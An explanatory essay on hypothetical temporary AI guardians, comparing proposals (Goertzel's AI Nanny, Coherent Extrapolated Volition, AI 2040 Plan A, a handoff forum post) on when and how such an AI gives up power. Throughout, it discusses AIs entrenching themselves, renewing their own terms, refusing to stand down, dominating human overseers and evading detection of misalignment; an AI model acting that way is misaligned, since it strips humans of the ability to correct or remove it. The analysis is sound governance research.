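# Temporary AI guardians: when they should give up power, who decides, and whether humans could take over

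## What a temporary guardian is, and the four questions its ending raises

A temporary AI guardian is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would protect humanity from certain catastrophes for a limited time and then give up the role. The proposals come from a small literature on the risks of advanced AI, and they respond to the concern that dangerous technology may arrive before anyone knows how to handle it. This technology includes engineered diseases and new weapons, but the larger concern is superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A rival state or company might build one first and then fail to control it.

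The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an early version of this reasoning in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), which rests on five premises. First, nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology. Second, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Third, the people who would have to watch for such damage fall further behind as this happens. Fourth, a protective AI is much easier to build than one that could be relied on to remake the world well. Fifth, a permanent brake on new technology would be bad. Goertzel presents the first four as likely facts and the fifth as a value judgement. The guardian is temporary because of the fifth premise, since the other four alone would support a permanent one. This is why Goertzel compares the guardian to a nanny, who watches over children while they grow up "and then goes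 away".

Timing matters so much because of alignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. No company knows how to secure it reliably. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects admissions of this from leaders of the big AI developers. It adds that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. One school of thought, described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), holds that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, because nobody could regain control of it or change its goals. People who believe this have a strong reason to want a guardian that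 prevents the first such mistake anywhere in the world, and about as strong a reason to be nervous of the guardian, which may itself be a superintelligence.

### The guardian and its neighbours

A guardian is an AI with enough power to prevent certain catastrophes worldwide and a mandate to do only that. It is temporary if its builders intend from the start that it will give up the role. The sunset condition is the rule that determines when its authority ends. This can be a fixed term, which is a date or a length of time, or a readiness condition, which is a state of the world, such as humanity being able to manage the danger. The judge is whoever has the authority to declare that the sunset condition has been met. A default rule determines whether the guardian's authority lapses or continues if nobody decides.

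Another question is who takes over. The receiver might be human institutions, another AI, or nobody. Handback means the return of authority from AIs to humans, so a guardian that passes its job to a second AI has ended its term without handback. A guardian stands down when it stops exercising its powers and does not obstruct the receiver.

Much depends on whether the guardian is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by the people in charge even when it could resist. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, likens this to a constitutional constraint in which the holder of power accepts that others may narrow or revoke its mandate. Researchers don't yet know whether anyone can build corrigibility into a system capable of defeating its overseers.

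A temporary AI guardian might at first look exactly like a permanent one, because the two could be the same machine with different sunset conditions, or with no such condition in the permanent one. The entry *Nanny AI* on the forum LessWrong allows for an AI that delays the Singularity (the runaway change that smarter-than-human AI might set off) until a set time has passed, until set conditions hold, or forever. Goertzel's later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) likewise discusses both temporary and permanent versions.

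An AI adviser differs in that it recommends and humans decide. Courts have already tried to maintain this distinction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided the score only informed the sentence and did not determine it. Rost thinks the distinction holds there because the gap in ability is modest and judges can still form their own view. It is harder to maintain with a far more capable adviser. If a president personally made every decision but based them all on an AI's briefings, it would be hard to say what the president was contributing.

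In a human-run pause, people and governments hold back AI development. The best-known call for one is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy think tank, launched in October 2025. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public firmly supports it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). This readiness condition could be vague or badly judged, but no powerful AI has to agree to stop when it is met. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a similar scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. People could still rely heavily on AI during a pause. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans in that scenario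 are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Writers on AI in 2026 use "handoff" to mean putting AIs in charge by giving them trust, decisions or both. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished the two in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026). In a trust-handoff, people put AIs in a position to ruin them if the AIs chose to, and so have to trust them not to. In a decision-handoff, the AIs decide, either outright or because the humans who must approve their proposals always do.

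A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program has made a small trust-handoff, because the AI could have planted security holes that nobody would notice. A programmer who also accepts the AI's design choices after only a glance has made a small decision-handoff. Kokotajlo takes his large examples from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario he wrote with colleagues. The large trust-handoff comes in September 2027, when an AI company asks its system Agent-4, which already helps to run the company's network security, to design its own successor. Humans still give the orders, but if Agent-4 is disloyal, the company is lost, and quite plausibly the world is too. The large decision-handoff has happened by July 2028 in one of the scenario's two endings. A human committee has formal authority over America's superintelligences, but whenever it objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why the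 committee was wrong, and the committee agreed. So when the AI negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, nobody on the committee raises a concern.

Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier rather than the king. So keeping a "human in the loop", who reviews and approves each action before it happens, does not by itself prevent a decision-handoff.

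Any guardian involves a large trust-handoff, because a system strong enough to stop every dangerous project on Earth could do a great deal else. The size of the decision-handoff depends on the design. A guardian might need a human vote before each intervention, or it might act first and report afterwards. Kokotajlo's reasons for accepting the trust-handoff are that the alternatives, such as an arms race on the brink of war, may be worse, and that rival states may want a guardian to enforce a bargain because neither trusts the other's humans to keep it.

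Handoffs vary in other ways too. People may trust a single copy of a single model, or many AIs from different companies that watch one another and could do harm only by colluding. The AIs might be able to take over easily or barely at all. They may be free to decide anything, or only to make proposals to opinionated humans who can veto them. One team, a government or humanity as a whole may hand over control, either of research alone or of every important decision. How capable the AIs are, who knows about the arrangement, and how easily the humans could reverse it also matter. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) treats full deference as the far end of a range, in which humans rely on the AI for everything and could not contain it if it turned against them. Humans can also defer on some tasks and keep others.

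This variation is the basis of the main criticism. The forum user Onni found both notions vague. Kokotajlo had written that an ideal world might avoid trust-handoff forever by having AIs watch one another, but he also used a network of AIs watching one another as his example of one extreme of trust-handoff. Onni added that employees could wreck almost any company if they all decided to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them. Without a line between handoff and no handoff, a prediction that it will happen in a given year can never turn out wrong. Onni also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust, and preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how concentrated power is in one AI.

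Kokotajlo's post had already called both kinds "spectra rather than binaries". In his reply, he was somewhat dissatisfied with his terms after the comparison with human society, and he asked for better ones. He did not accept that the concepts are unfalsifiable, but he agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure.

Pistillo and colleagues have since proposed some ways to measure handoff in a narrower sense, meaning AI companies' delegation of their own research to AI agents. This covers doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions, with decision-making the least advanced. The AI model Claude led 26% of the research and development work at its maker, Anthropic, in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but people still set the higher-level direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. One proposed test is to slip deliberately flawed AI proposals in front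 of the humans who must authorise them and count how many they override. That would be a fair way to tell whether the humans are exercising judgment or just approving what the AI proposes, but it would be much less useful for telling whether the AI could seize power.

Onni has a point about dating the handoff, and people on the other side of the argument partly agree. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible AI company, allows that there may be no clear handoff point. The plan predicts that companies will in practice hand off without deciding to, as humans become too slow to follow events. A guardian that nobody appointed would have no written condition for giving up power.

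### Getting the decisions back without the power

The distinction between handing over trust and handing over decisions is imprecise but still useful, especially when a guardian's term ends. In *AI 2027*, humans hand over trust first and decisions later. They could easily take them back in the reverse order, regaining the decisions but never reaching the point where they no longer have to trust the guardian. Suppose the child king comes of age. The vizier gives up the royal seal, leaves the council and never again offers an opinion, but keeps command of the only army. The king now makes every decision, but only for as long as the vizier allows it.

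Political philosophers call the king's position domination. Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's life, whether or not anyone uses it, and freedom as its absence. Rost applies this to a superintelligence with a public role that is restricted to a specified domain, subject to human override and periodically reauthorised. Rost finds that the domination remains even if the AI is trying to fulfil its mandate. When human institutions dominate, reformers can restructure the oversight or replace the officials, but the AI's domination comes from the gap in ability between it and humans, which no change of rules removes.

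Writing about handback tends to focus on returning decisions to humans. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives several reasons why AIs might do this. They might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, finish their limited task, or find that finishing it would require a level of capability they could not make trustworthy. They might also discover that they were misaligned and be honest enough to act on it. In each case, the AIs could remain as strong as before. To return the trust as well, someone would have to dismantle the guardian's means of control or set up a counterweight to them, and a sufficiently capable guardian might be able to rebuild what it had lost.

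It is not obvious that everyone should want a guardian to give up its power, since one that kept its strength in reserve could return if a rogue AI appeared. Redwood Research hopes for AIs that stay corrigible to some human-run body while humans keep the long-run decisions about values, which does not require the AIs to become weak. By Pettit's standard, the AIs would still dominate humans unless human control over them was effective. The disagreement is about how far humans can rely on corrigibility.

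### Four questions

One question is what triggers the end of the guardianship. The trigger could be a date, a state of the world, or a mix of the two, with a default rule that applies if people put off deciding.

Who judges whether the trigger has occurred? The guardian may be the best-informed candidate, but it also has the most at stake. Kokotajlo compares handing over decisions to hiring a chief executive who obeys every order but tolerates more or less risk than the board does. Even if it were honest, a guardian like that could report that the world was not ready when its makers would have said it was.

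Does the guardian comply? It might stand down, refuse, or stand down and keep the army.

Can the receiver cope? Human institutions may survive on paper while the skill to do the guardian's work drains out of them.

Good answers to three of these questions do not make up for a bad answer to the fourth. For example, a hypothetical treaty installs a guardian for thirty years to find and stop unlicensed superintelligence projects. The end date is clear, an independent court confirms that it has come, and the guardian switches off its interception systems and gives its files to a human agency. The agency has a budget and four hundred staff, but none of them has ever run an investigation without the guardian's help. Eleven weeks later a new project starts, and the agency finds it too late to stop it.

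If the agency does have thirty years of real practice but the guardian declines to switch off, the skilled staff have nothing to take over. If the guardian is obedient but the court can extend its term in an emergency, and the court's only evidence about emergencies comes from the guardian, the court may extend the term every time in good faith. Even if the court is independent, the guardian is willing and the agency is ready, the treaty may have no end date and instead end "when the danger has passed". They would then be waiting for a day that none of them would know how to recognise.

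## What the main proposals say about their own end

The main proposals for a temporary guardian, or something close to one, come from two essays, a scenario and a forum post. They are meant to get humanity through a dangerous period, and they generally describe how the arrangement would start in more detail than how it would end. It takes some inference to work out what would trigger the end in each case, who would judge it, who would take over, what would happen if nobody decided, and whether anyone could end the guardian's authority early.

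### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel imagined the AI Nanny as only mildly superhuman, by which he meant perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a massive contingent of robots. Its designers would program in seven goals. Three are strong inhibitions: against changing these goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The other four are mandates:

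- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful resources such as food, water and housing
- to stop anyone from developing technology that could get in the way of its other goals
- to be open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals
- to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

This job is broader than that of a guardian in the strict sense, which only prevents catastrophes. Whoever took over from the Nanny might also have to run the world's medicine and food supply.

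Goertzel's sunset condition can be read as a deadline or as a fixed term. The Nanny must hand over power within 200 years. He calls that figure somewhat arbitrary and says he inserted it for convenience of discussion, so the exact number matters little. Read literally, "within" would let the Nanny hand over after five years if a suitable successor existed. But Goertzel also considers what would happen if people worked out how to build a safe, self-improving superintelligence only 20 years after launch. He accepts that they would have to wait another 180 years, and replies that they would be having a pretty good time and that patience is a virtue. On that reading, 200 years is a fixed term. His reply also assumes that the Nanny is working well and keeping people safe from death. If it were working badly, the extra 180 years would be the worst part of the plan.

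If the 200 years pass and nobody has solved the problem, Goertzel would launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control that it or the humans have thought of by then. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the Nanny's list of goals, which requires it to cede control to a more intelligent AI by year 200, whether or not anyone knows how to make that AI safe. Somebody would have to change the mandate first, and the Nanny has a strong inhibition against changing its goals. Goertzel doesn't say who would order the relaunch. Humans could hardly relaunch a system that controls the world's robots unless it let them. If the Nanny made the decision, it could renew its own term, and the limit would no longer be fixed.

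The Nanny hands power to another AI, not back to humans. The metaphor can obscure this, since children who outgrow a nanny go on to run their own lives. Humans spend the Nanny's term researching what kind of successor they want. When Goertzel imagines someone asking what happens afterwards, he answers that he has no idea, and that this is the whole point of the delay. He hopes to have several copies of himself, some much as he is now and others merged with far more powerful minds, and he hopes that anyone who prefers to remain an ordinary human can do so. The Nanny's goals include none of this and require only that the successor be more intelligent. The Nanny's inhibition against actions that most people would oppose might stop it from choosing an obviously bad successor. Goertzel doesn't say who would certify a good successor, or how people would develop it under a Nanny that suppresses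 threatening technology.

He himself raises the problem of early ending. Someone might see a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake. His entire reply is "Oops," which admits the problem but offers no way to recover.

The goals offer some softer means of correction. Humans could argue that the Nanny had misread its instructions, although this wouldn't help if it had read them correctly and the instructions were bad. Goertzel concedes that it might also misinterpret the mandate to be open-minded, and he recommends getting a feel for the system before giving it too much power. The inhibition against unpopular actions could in principle stop the Nanny from staying in power once most people wanted it gone, but only if staying counts as an action, which the Nanny itself would decide.

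Goertzel discusses an override only as a danger, in which the developers secretly make the Nanny obey only them. He replies that people who suspected this would probably capture and torture the developers for the password, which gives the developers a good reason not to do it. He adds that an open, international and democratic project would make a secret override less likely. He doesn't consider a public off switch that could end the Nanny's authority but not direct it. Such a switch would be less useful to a would-be dictator than a password, though anyone with a forbidden AI project would still want to control it.

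Goertzel's 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, starts from Chalmers's suggestion that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humanity or human-level AI lost the motivation and abandoned the effort. Building a Nanny is one way this could happen. The temporary version has a different sunset condition, under which the delay lasts until humanity more fully understands how to bring about a Singularity in a positive way. This readiness condition would deal with the complaint about waiting 180 years for no reason, but someone would have to judge how much humanity understands, which a fixed end date does not require.

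### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

An older proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), has a much less visible ending. It describes a superintelligence that would act on what humanity would want under better conditions. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew the facts. The AI would similarly estimate what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

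This is a far broader mandate than a guardian's. But Yudkowsky also described the AI as a kind of emergency first aid for civilisation. He said the best solution he could imagine was to live under it "not forever, but to give humanity a breathing space to grow up".

Yudkowsky designed the first AI so that it could end, and he expected it to turn into something else, but he set no date and did not require it to stop. He called the programmers' code an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would prefer. Once the AI had a good enough approximation of humanity's volition, that volition could write a new superintelligence, a legislative procedure or a constitution. He repeated the point on a mailing list in June 2004, writing that the collective volition might choose to write some code other than a "Friendly AI", his term for an AI that is safe and does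 what humanity would want.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes several ways the AI's role could end. If people's extrapolated volitions opposed using extrapolated volitions to run the world, the AI would replace itself with something they did want, or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky insisted that this was not an added escape clause, because an AI that does what humanity would want will stop if humanity would want it to.

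The AI's guardianship could also end gradually. The AI overrides people's choices only where they conflict with what those people would want on reflection. As people become wiser and better informed, these conflicts become rarer, until a direct vote could decide instead. This is the closest thing in the essay to handing power back. The AI might still exist and be just as powerful, but it would be carrying out decisions that people had made in the ordinary way.

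If people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky called it a "huge no-no" to force a confident answer out of a procedure that has proved inadequate. In effect, the AI's authority lapses by default if the calculation fails. The rule doesn't cover cases where the calculation gives a clear answer but living humans disagree about whether to accept it.

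After launch, the AI in each of these cases decides by its own estimate of what humanity would want. Living people could protest, and Yudkowsky said that the rules change if people scream, but they couldn't vote the AI out until it found that their votes matched their volitions. They also might not learn its reasons. Yudkowsky guessed that it would hurt people if the AI argued with them or even displayed its internal reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies rather than ask a machine for them. That may be right about philosophy, but without its reasons, people who thought the AI should have stopped by now would have no way to tell whether it had correctly found them unready or had made a mistake.

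On the mailing list, Yudkowsky responded to the worry that an AI shouldn't judge its own term. He argued that if the AI works correctly, the collective volition decides about the AI's code, rather than being an external thing that an independent AI tries to satisfy. There is then no separate agent with an interest in staying in power. This seems fair for an AI that works correctly, but it doesn't help if the AI works incorrectly, which is when people would most want an ending they could enforce. A later entry on the reference site Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, restricts the proposal to cases where the AI is extremely advanced and you are extremely confident that you can align it on complicated targets.

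Before launch, humans have much more power over the AI. Yudkowsky forbids the programmers to steer a running system towards the results they like, since this would amount to taking over the world, but he lets them switch it off. They could vote to do so, or appoint a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He wasn't sure a Last Judge would be necessary, and he worried that a present-day judge might veto real moral progress. Most abolitionists of 1800 would similarly have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had been shown the America of 2000, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea. He also thought the programmers should have at most about three attempts, because picking through many possible outcomes would give them too much influence over the future.

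"There must come a time" when someone sets the AI irrevocably in motion and the programmers have no further special role. From that point humans can no longer end the guardianship early, and they lose this power before anyone has seen how the system behaves when it is actually in charge.

The temporary first AI could also leave permanent rules behind. Yudkowsky guessed that its successor would have a built-in bill of rights, which might bind every later system that humanity voted for, even if people changed their minds. He refused to write such a list into the first AI because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

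### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* became public on 9 July 2026, when Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it. The AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China put almost all of the world's AI chips under joint monitoring and raise the permitted level of AI capability together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are roughly as capable as top human geniuses, and these AIs then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.

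Alexander says the pause can't last forever. Arms treaties tend to collapse within a few decades. According to the plan, an estimated 1.5% of existing chips could escape detection, and a government secretly using them might get a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would gradually make dangerous AI possible on hardware that is easy to hide.

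In Alexander's proposal, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, around 2040, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government and keep the policy layer. The American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. But an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse if somebody attempted a coup and tried to launch them for no reason. Alexander argues that treaty breakdown, cheating and nuclear war all come from humans doing bad things, and that a fully aligned AI with the final say would prevent them.

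An AI in this position largely fits the definition of a guardian, because it has the power to prevent certain catastrophes while humans keep the rest of government. Whether the arrangement is temporary is much less clear. Alexander's description of the handover includes no end date, no condition for returning the powers and no procedure for humans to take the missiles back. An unofficial *Executive summary*, which quotes the scenario at length, also ends its outline of the plan with humans handing over control. One of the scenario's more than a dozen supplements may provide for a recall, but if so, it isn't prominent enough to appear in either description of the handover.

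The AIs hold the missiles because humans might misuse them, and a president who could quickly cancel the arrangement could then launch them. A slower recall procedure would be less dangerous. For example, the two governments might both have to agree and then wait five years before regaining control. Alexander's argument for the handover doesn't rule out such a procedure.

The plan provides for reversal before the handover. Under Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal breaks down, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its computers rather than let America have them. The reverse happens in Mongolia. According to the *Executive summary*, this can both punish a government for defecting and roll back AI capabilities if something goes horribly wrong.

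The threat is credible while humans command the armies on both sides. AIs with the final say over the most serious uses of force could presumably stop humans from carrying it out. That would be good if the AIs were aligned and the humans were about to start a war, but very bad if the humans had discovered that the AIs were misaligned. Much therefore depends on how certain people can be in 2040 that they have solved alignment.

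The AIs also decide what happens next. In the scenario, they start building superintelligence soon after the handover, though Alexander says this is just for narrative flow. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he would give them that long. The superintelligences would help plan humanity's long-term future in consultation with human governments. The AIs of 2040 may therefore have a successor to hand power to after all. As with the Nanny, that successor would be a more capable AI, and the AIs of 2040 would choose the date.

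In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked how the superintelligences in the scenario's epilogue came to be so good at philosophy. One of the scenario's authors agreed that this might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The author also said that by this point humans should in practice mostly be handing off to the AIs. The team therefore seems to regard the transfer of 2040 as one step in a larger handoff, which would explain why a way to reverse it isn't among their main concerns.

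The pace has attracted more criticism. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan during its development, would prefer a slower handoff than the scenario describes, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), which adds that Mowshowitz and the plan's authors would too. More time would help people find mistakes before the transfer, but it wouldn't give them a new way to correct them afterwards.

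The condition for starting a handoff is better developed. The roadmap described in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* requires, at a minimum, that an AI be able to automate both AI research and the continuing technical work of keeping AI safe. The roadmap is meant for a situation with much less time than Plan A allows, but it at least gives people something to test. Alexander's account has no comparable test for deciding that the handoff has gone wrong.

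### Handback by the AIs' own choice

The 2026 forum post on civilisational handoff is more optimistic about reversing the handoff, and lists reasons why AIs might return decisions to humans. Its author assumes that humans have handed over both trust and decisions, and hopes that the AIs will then limit themselves to minimal goals and conservative means.

The minimal goals are to end the period of acute risk, to prevent illegitimate concentrations of power such as coups, and to protect people's ability to deliberate from superhumanly persuasive AI. Ending the acute risk might mean defeating a rogue superintelligence or negotiating with one. Conservative means include staying at roughly human intelligence, keeping industrial growth within reasonable bounds, and asking real people about their values even when simulating them would be more efficient.

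These limits support each other. The AIs are not reliably aligned at every level of capability or in every situation, so they should avoid becoming much smarter or changing the world beyond recognition. Settling space or starting an industrial explosion would require a better understanding of human values, which the AIs probably couldn't get by conservative means. Leaving those projects for later keeps the guardianship's job small enough to finish, which gives it a natural end.

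The AIs might hand back authority for four reasons. First, they might finish the job, in which case they would return authority before the next phase begins. Second, the handoff might prove to have been a mistake, either because it lacked a broad enough consensus or because people had overestimated the outside danger. Third, the AIs might be unable to make themselves trustworthy with the capabilities, or in the unfamiliar conditions, that the job requires. Fourth, they might notice their own misalignment and admit it, or see misaligned values spreading among AIs and hand back authority before they adopt those values themselves.

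These reasons would leave humans in very different positions. An AI that hands back power because it has finished its job gives them a safer world, and one that finds the original danger was exaggerated might do the same. An AI that hands back power because it can't be trusted with the necessary capabilities leaves them an unfinished job, possibly with a rogue superintelligence still at large. The author suggests that human decision-making might be inherently safer in some ways, since it is easier to steal a model's weights and simulate it than to do the equivalent to a person, but this doesn't make humans any better at catching a rogue superintelligence.

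All four reasons are predictions about what the AIs might decide, so humans couldn't invoke any of them as a rule. If the AIs never reach any of these conclusions, they stay in charge, and the post sets no date after which they would have to justify staying. A misaligned and dishonest AI wouldn't hand back power for the fourth reason, so the proposal copes only with partial misalignment. The author thinks handback is likely enough that humans should keep their decision-making institutions during the handoff. This is useful advice however the guardianship ends, but it only prepares humans to take power back, and the AIs still decide whether to return it.

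Forum discussion has also produced the idea of a guardian with a term of office that humanity could renew or end. Humanity, rather than the guardian, would then judge when the guardian should give up power. If renewal required a vote, a deadlock would remove the guardian, but if ending the term required one, the guardian would stay even if perhaps 49% of people wanted to remove it.

### The proposals side by side

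The four fuller proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Trigger | Judge | Receiver | Default rule | Early ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | 200 years; in the 2012 article, better understanding or never | Not stated | A more intelligent AI | Must cede control by year 200; no rule if there is no safe successor | None, though humans may argue that it has misread its goals |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | Humanity's extrapolated volition prefers something else | The AI's estimate of that volition | Whatever that volition chooses, possibly direct voting | Stops if it can't find a coherent answer; otherwise continues | Off switch before launch only |
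| Plan A, after the transfer of about 2040 | None given for return to humans; superintelligence follows when it is safe | The AIs, on when superintelligence is safe | Superintelligence, in consultation with human governments | None given | None given after the transfer |
| Civilisational handoff post | Any of four conclusions that the AIs might reach | The AIs | Human institutions | None given | None that humans could invoke |

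The columns with the fewest entries are the default rule and early ending. A guardian that already controls the missiles or the robots will go on controlling them until something makes it stop, so omitting a default rule in effect means the guardian stays in power. Goertzel's Nanny is a partial exception because its mandate requires it to hand over the world by year 200, but to something more intelligent than itself.

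Few proposals let people end a guardianship early, which may be partly because it is hard to do this safely. A switch that lets the public remove a bad guardian could also let a rogue AI company remove a good one. To address this, Yudkowsky limits the off switch to the period before launch, and Plan A's self-destructing data centres clearly work only before the transfer. In both cases, people have to find any serious flaw before the AI has the powers that would make the flaw dangerous.

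More entries in the judge column are filled in, but most of them name an AI. Yudkowsky chose an AI judge deliberately, and the handoff post assumes one. Goertzel names no judge, which in practice probably leaves the decision to the Nanny, since nobody else could enforce a different one.

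## Ending on a fixed date: terms, renewals and the record of emergency powers

The simplest sunset condition is a date. Goertzel's 200 years is one, at least on the stricter reading, and a treaty could instead set thirty years or five. Everyone can tell when a date has come, so the guardian can't plausibly dispute it. The drawback is that people have to choose the date at the start, when they know least about how the guardian will behave and how long they will need it.

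A fixed term ends too early if humanity still can't manage the danger without the guardian, and too late if humanity could have done so years before. During those extra years, the guardian holds power that it might misuse or that might become impossible to take back. Officials who have the choice tend to extend, probably in part because they could be blamed for a disaster that followed an early ending, while the harm from a late ending may go unnoticed.

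Most fixed terms can be extended, so the default rule matters about as much as the number of years. Deadlock, laziness and forgetfulness tend to end authority too early if it lapses unless somebody renews it, and too late if it continues unless somebody stops it. It also matters who renews it, as with the relaunch of Goertzel's Nanny.

### How long should a term be?

A small model with invented numbers helps compare the two errors. Suppose the guardian has a chance g in each year of its term of going permanently wrong, either by entrenching itself or by doing serious harm. Humanity becomes ready to take over at a steady rate L per year. If the guardian stops while humanity is unready, catastrophe follows with probability H.

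Over a term of T years, the guardian avoids going wrong with probability exp(−gT), and humanity is still unready at the end with probability exp(−LT). Things turn out well only if the guardian behaves for the whole term and its departure doesn't lead to catastrophe. The total risk is therefore:

risk = 1 − exp(−gT) × (1 − H × exp(−LT))

This illustration uses 0.2% for g, 2% for L (an average wait of 50 years) and 50% for H. Nobody knows the real values.

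| Term | Guardian has gone wrong by the end | Humanity still unready at the end | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 years | 4% | 67% | 36% |
| 50 years | 10% | 37% | 26% |
| 85 years | 16% | 18% | 23% |
| 100 years | 18% | 14% | 24% |
| 200 years | 33% | 2% | 34% |

The best term is about 85 years. (In general it is ln(H(L + g)/g) divided by L, or zero if that is negative.) Any term from about 50 to 130 years comes within three percentage points of the lowest risk. Terms outside that range are riskier, and on these numbers a 200-year term is about as risky as a 25-year one, though for nearly opposite reasons.

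The best term depends heavily on g, the yearly chance of the guardian going wrong. If g is 1% rather than 0.2%, the best term drops to about 20 years and the risk is still 46%, hardly better than the 50% with no guardian. If g is 2% or more, the best term is zero. People who disagree about whether a guardian should serve for ten years or a hundred may be disagreeing about how far they trust it.

If the guardian could instead stop at the exact moment when humanity became ready, the risk would fall to about 9%, or g/(g + L), which is the chance that the guardian goes wrong before that moment. So even the best fixed date is about 14 percentage points riskier than knowing exactly when to stop.

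Renewable terms can recover most of that. If a faultless judge reviews the guardian every ten years and ends its authority at the first review after humanity becomes ready, the risk is about 10%. But a judge who renews every time out of habit makes the guardianship permanent in practice, and the chance that the guardian has gone wrong reaches 63% after 500 years.

The model leaves out a lot. It holds g constant, although a guardian might be most dangerous in its first few years, before anyone has seen it work, or might grow more dangerous as people forget how to live without it. Early danger favours longer terms, since most of the risk has passed by year ten, while growing danger favours shorter ones. The model also assumes that readiness arrives on its own, but a deadline might make people prepare faster, and a comfortable guardianship might make them stop preparing.

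Publishing the date would also let anyone who wanted to build a forbidden superintelligence have the chips and staff ready by then, which would raise H. The model also treats a guardian that stays for ever but does no other harm as equal to a catastrophe, which many people would dispute. Someone who thought it much less bad would use a smaller g and choose a longer term.

The most doubtful assumption is that the guardian will give up power in year T. Nobody has tested this with an AI, but people have often given other people great power until a fixed date.

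### Six months in Rome

The Roman dictatorship is the standard example of a fixed term that worked. In an extreme emergency, the Senate could have a dictator appointed with full authority. According to Rost, the term lasted six months at most, and the dictator had to preserve the existing constitutional order. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once, more than five months early.

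The story comes from historians who wrote centuries later and admired the man, so some details may be legend. The general pattern is better established. Romans appointed dictators for about three centuries, until 202 BC, and the dictators generally gave up power on time. The office then went unused for 120 years.

Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC after winning a civil war. He had no end date, and his task was to write laws and reorganise the state, so the old limits of a fixed term and a narrow task no longer applied. He still gave up the office within about three years. Caesar received a ten-year dictatorship in 46 BC and one for life early in 44 BC, and a group of senators killed him a few weeks later.

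The soldiers' loyalty mattered more than the length of the term limit. Sulla and Caesar did not have to break the six-month rule, because new laws and decrees gave them different terms. The bodies that passed these had little choice, since both men commanded veteran armies that were loyal to them personally. Earlier dictators led citizens who expected to go back to their farms, and could not have kept them in the field for a private war against the Senate.

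This fits Rost's account of why the Roman dictatorship worked. The dictator had only a limited advantage over everyone else, he belonged to a community that expected him to give the power back and could make him do so, and he faced credible political and personal consequences if he didn't. Rost cites the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who say modern emergency powers built on the Roman pattern have a design problem because the mechanisms for granting authority are stronger than those for taking it back.

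### One year at a time in Washington

The United States has tried to fix this with a better default rule. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, as the journalist Becky Little recounts. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one in 1933 over the banks, Truman had declared another, and Nixon the other two. The banking emergency had lasted forty years only because nobody had got round to ending it.

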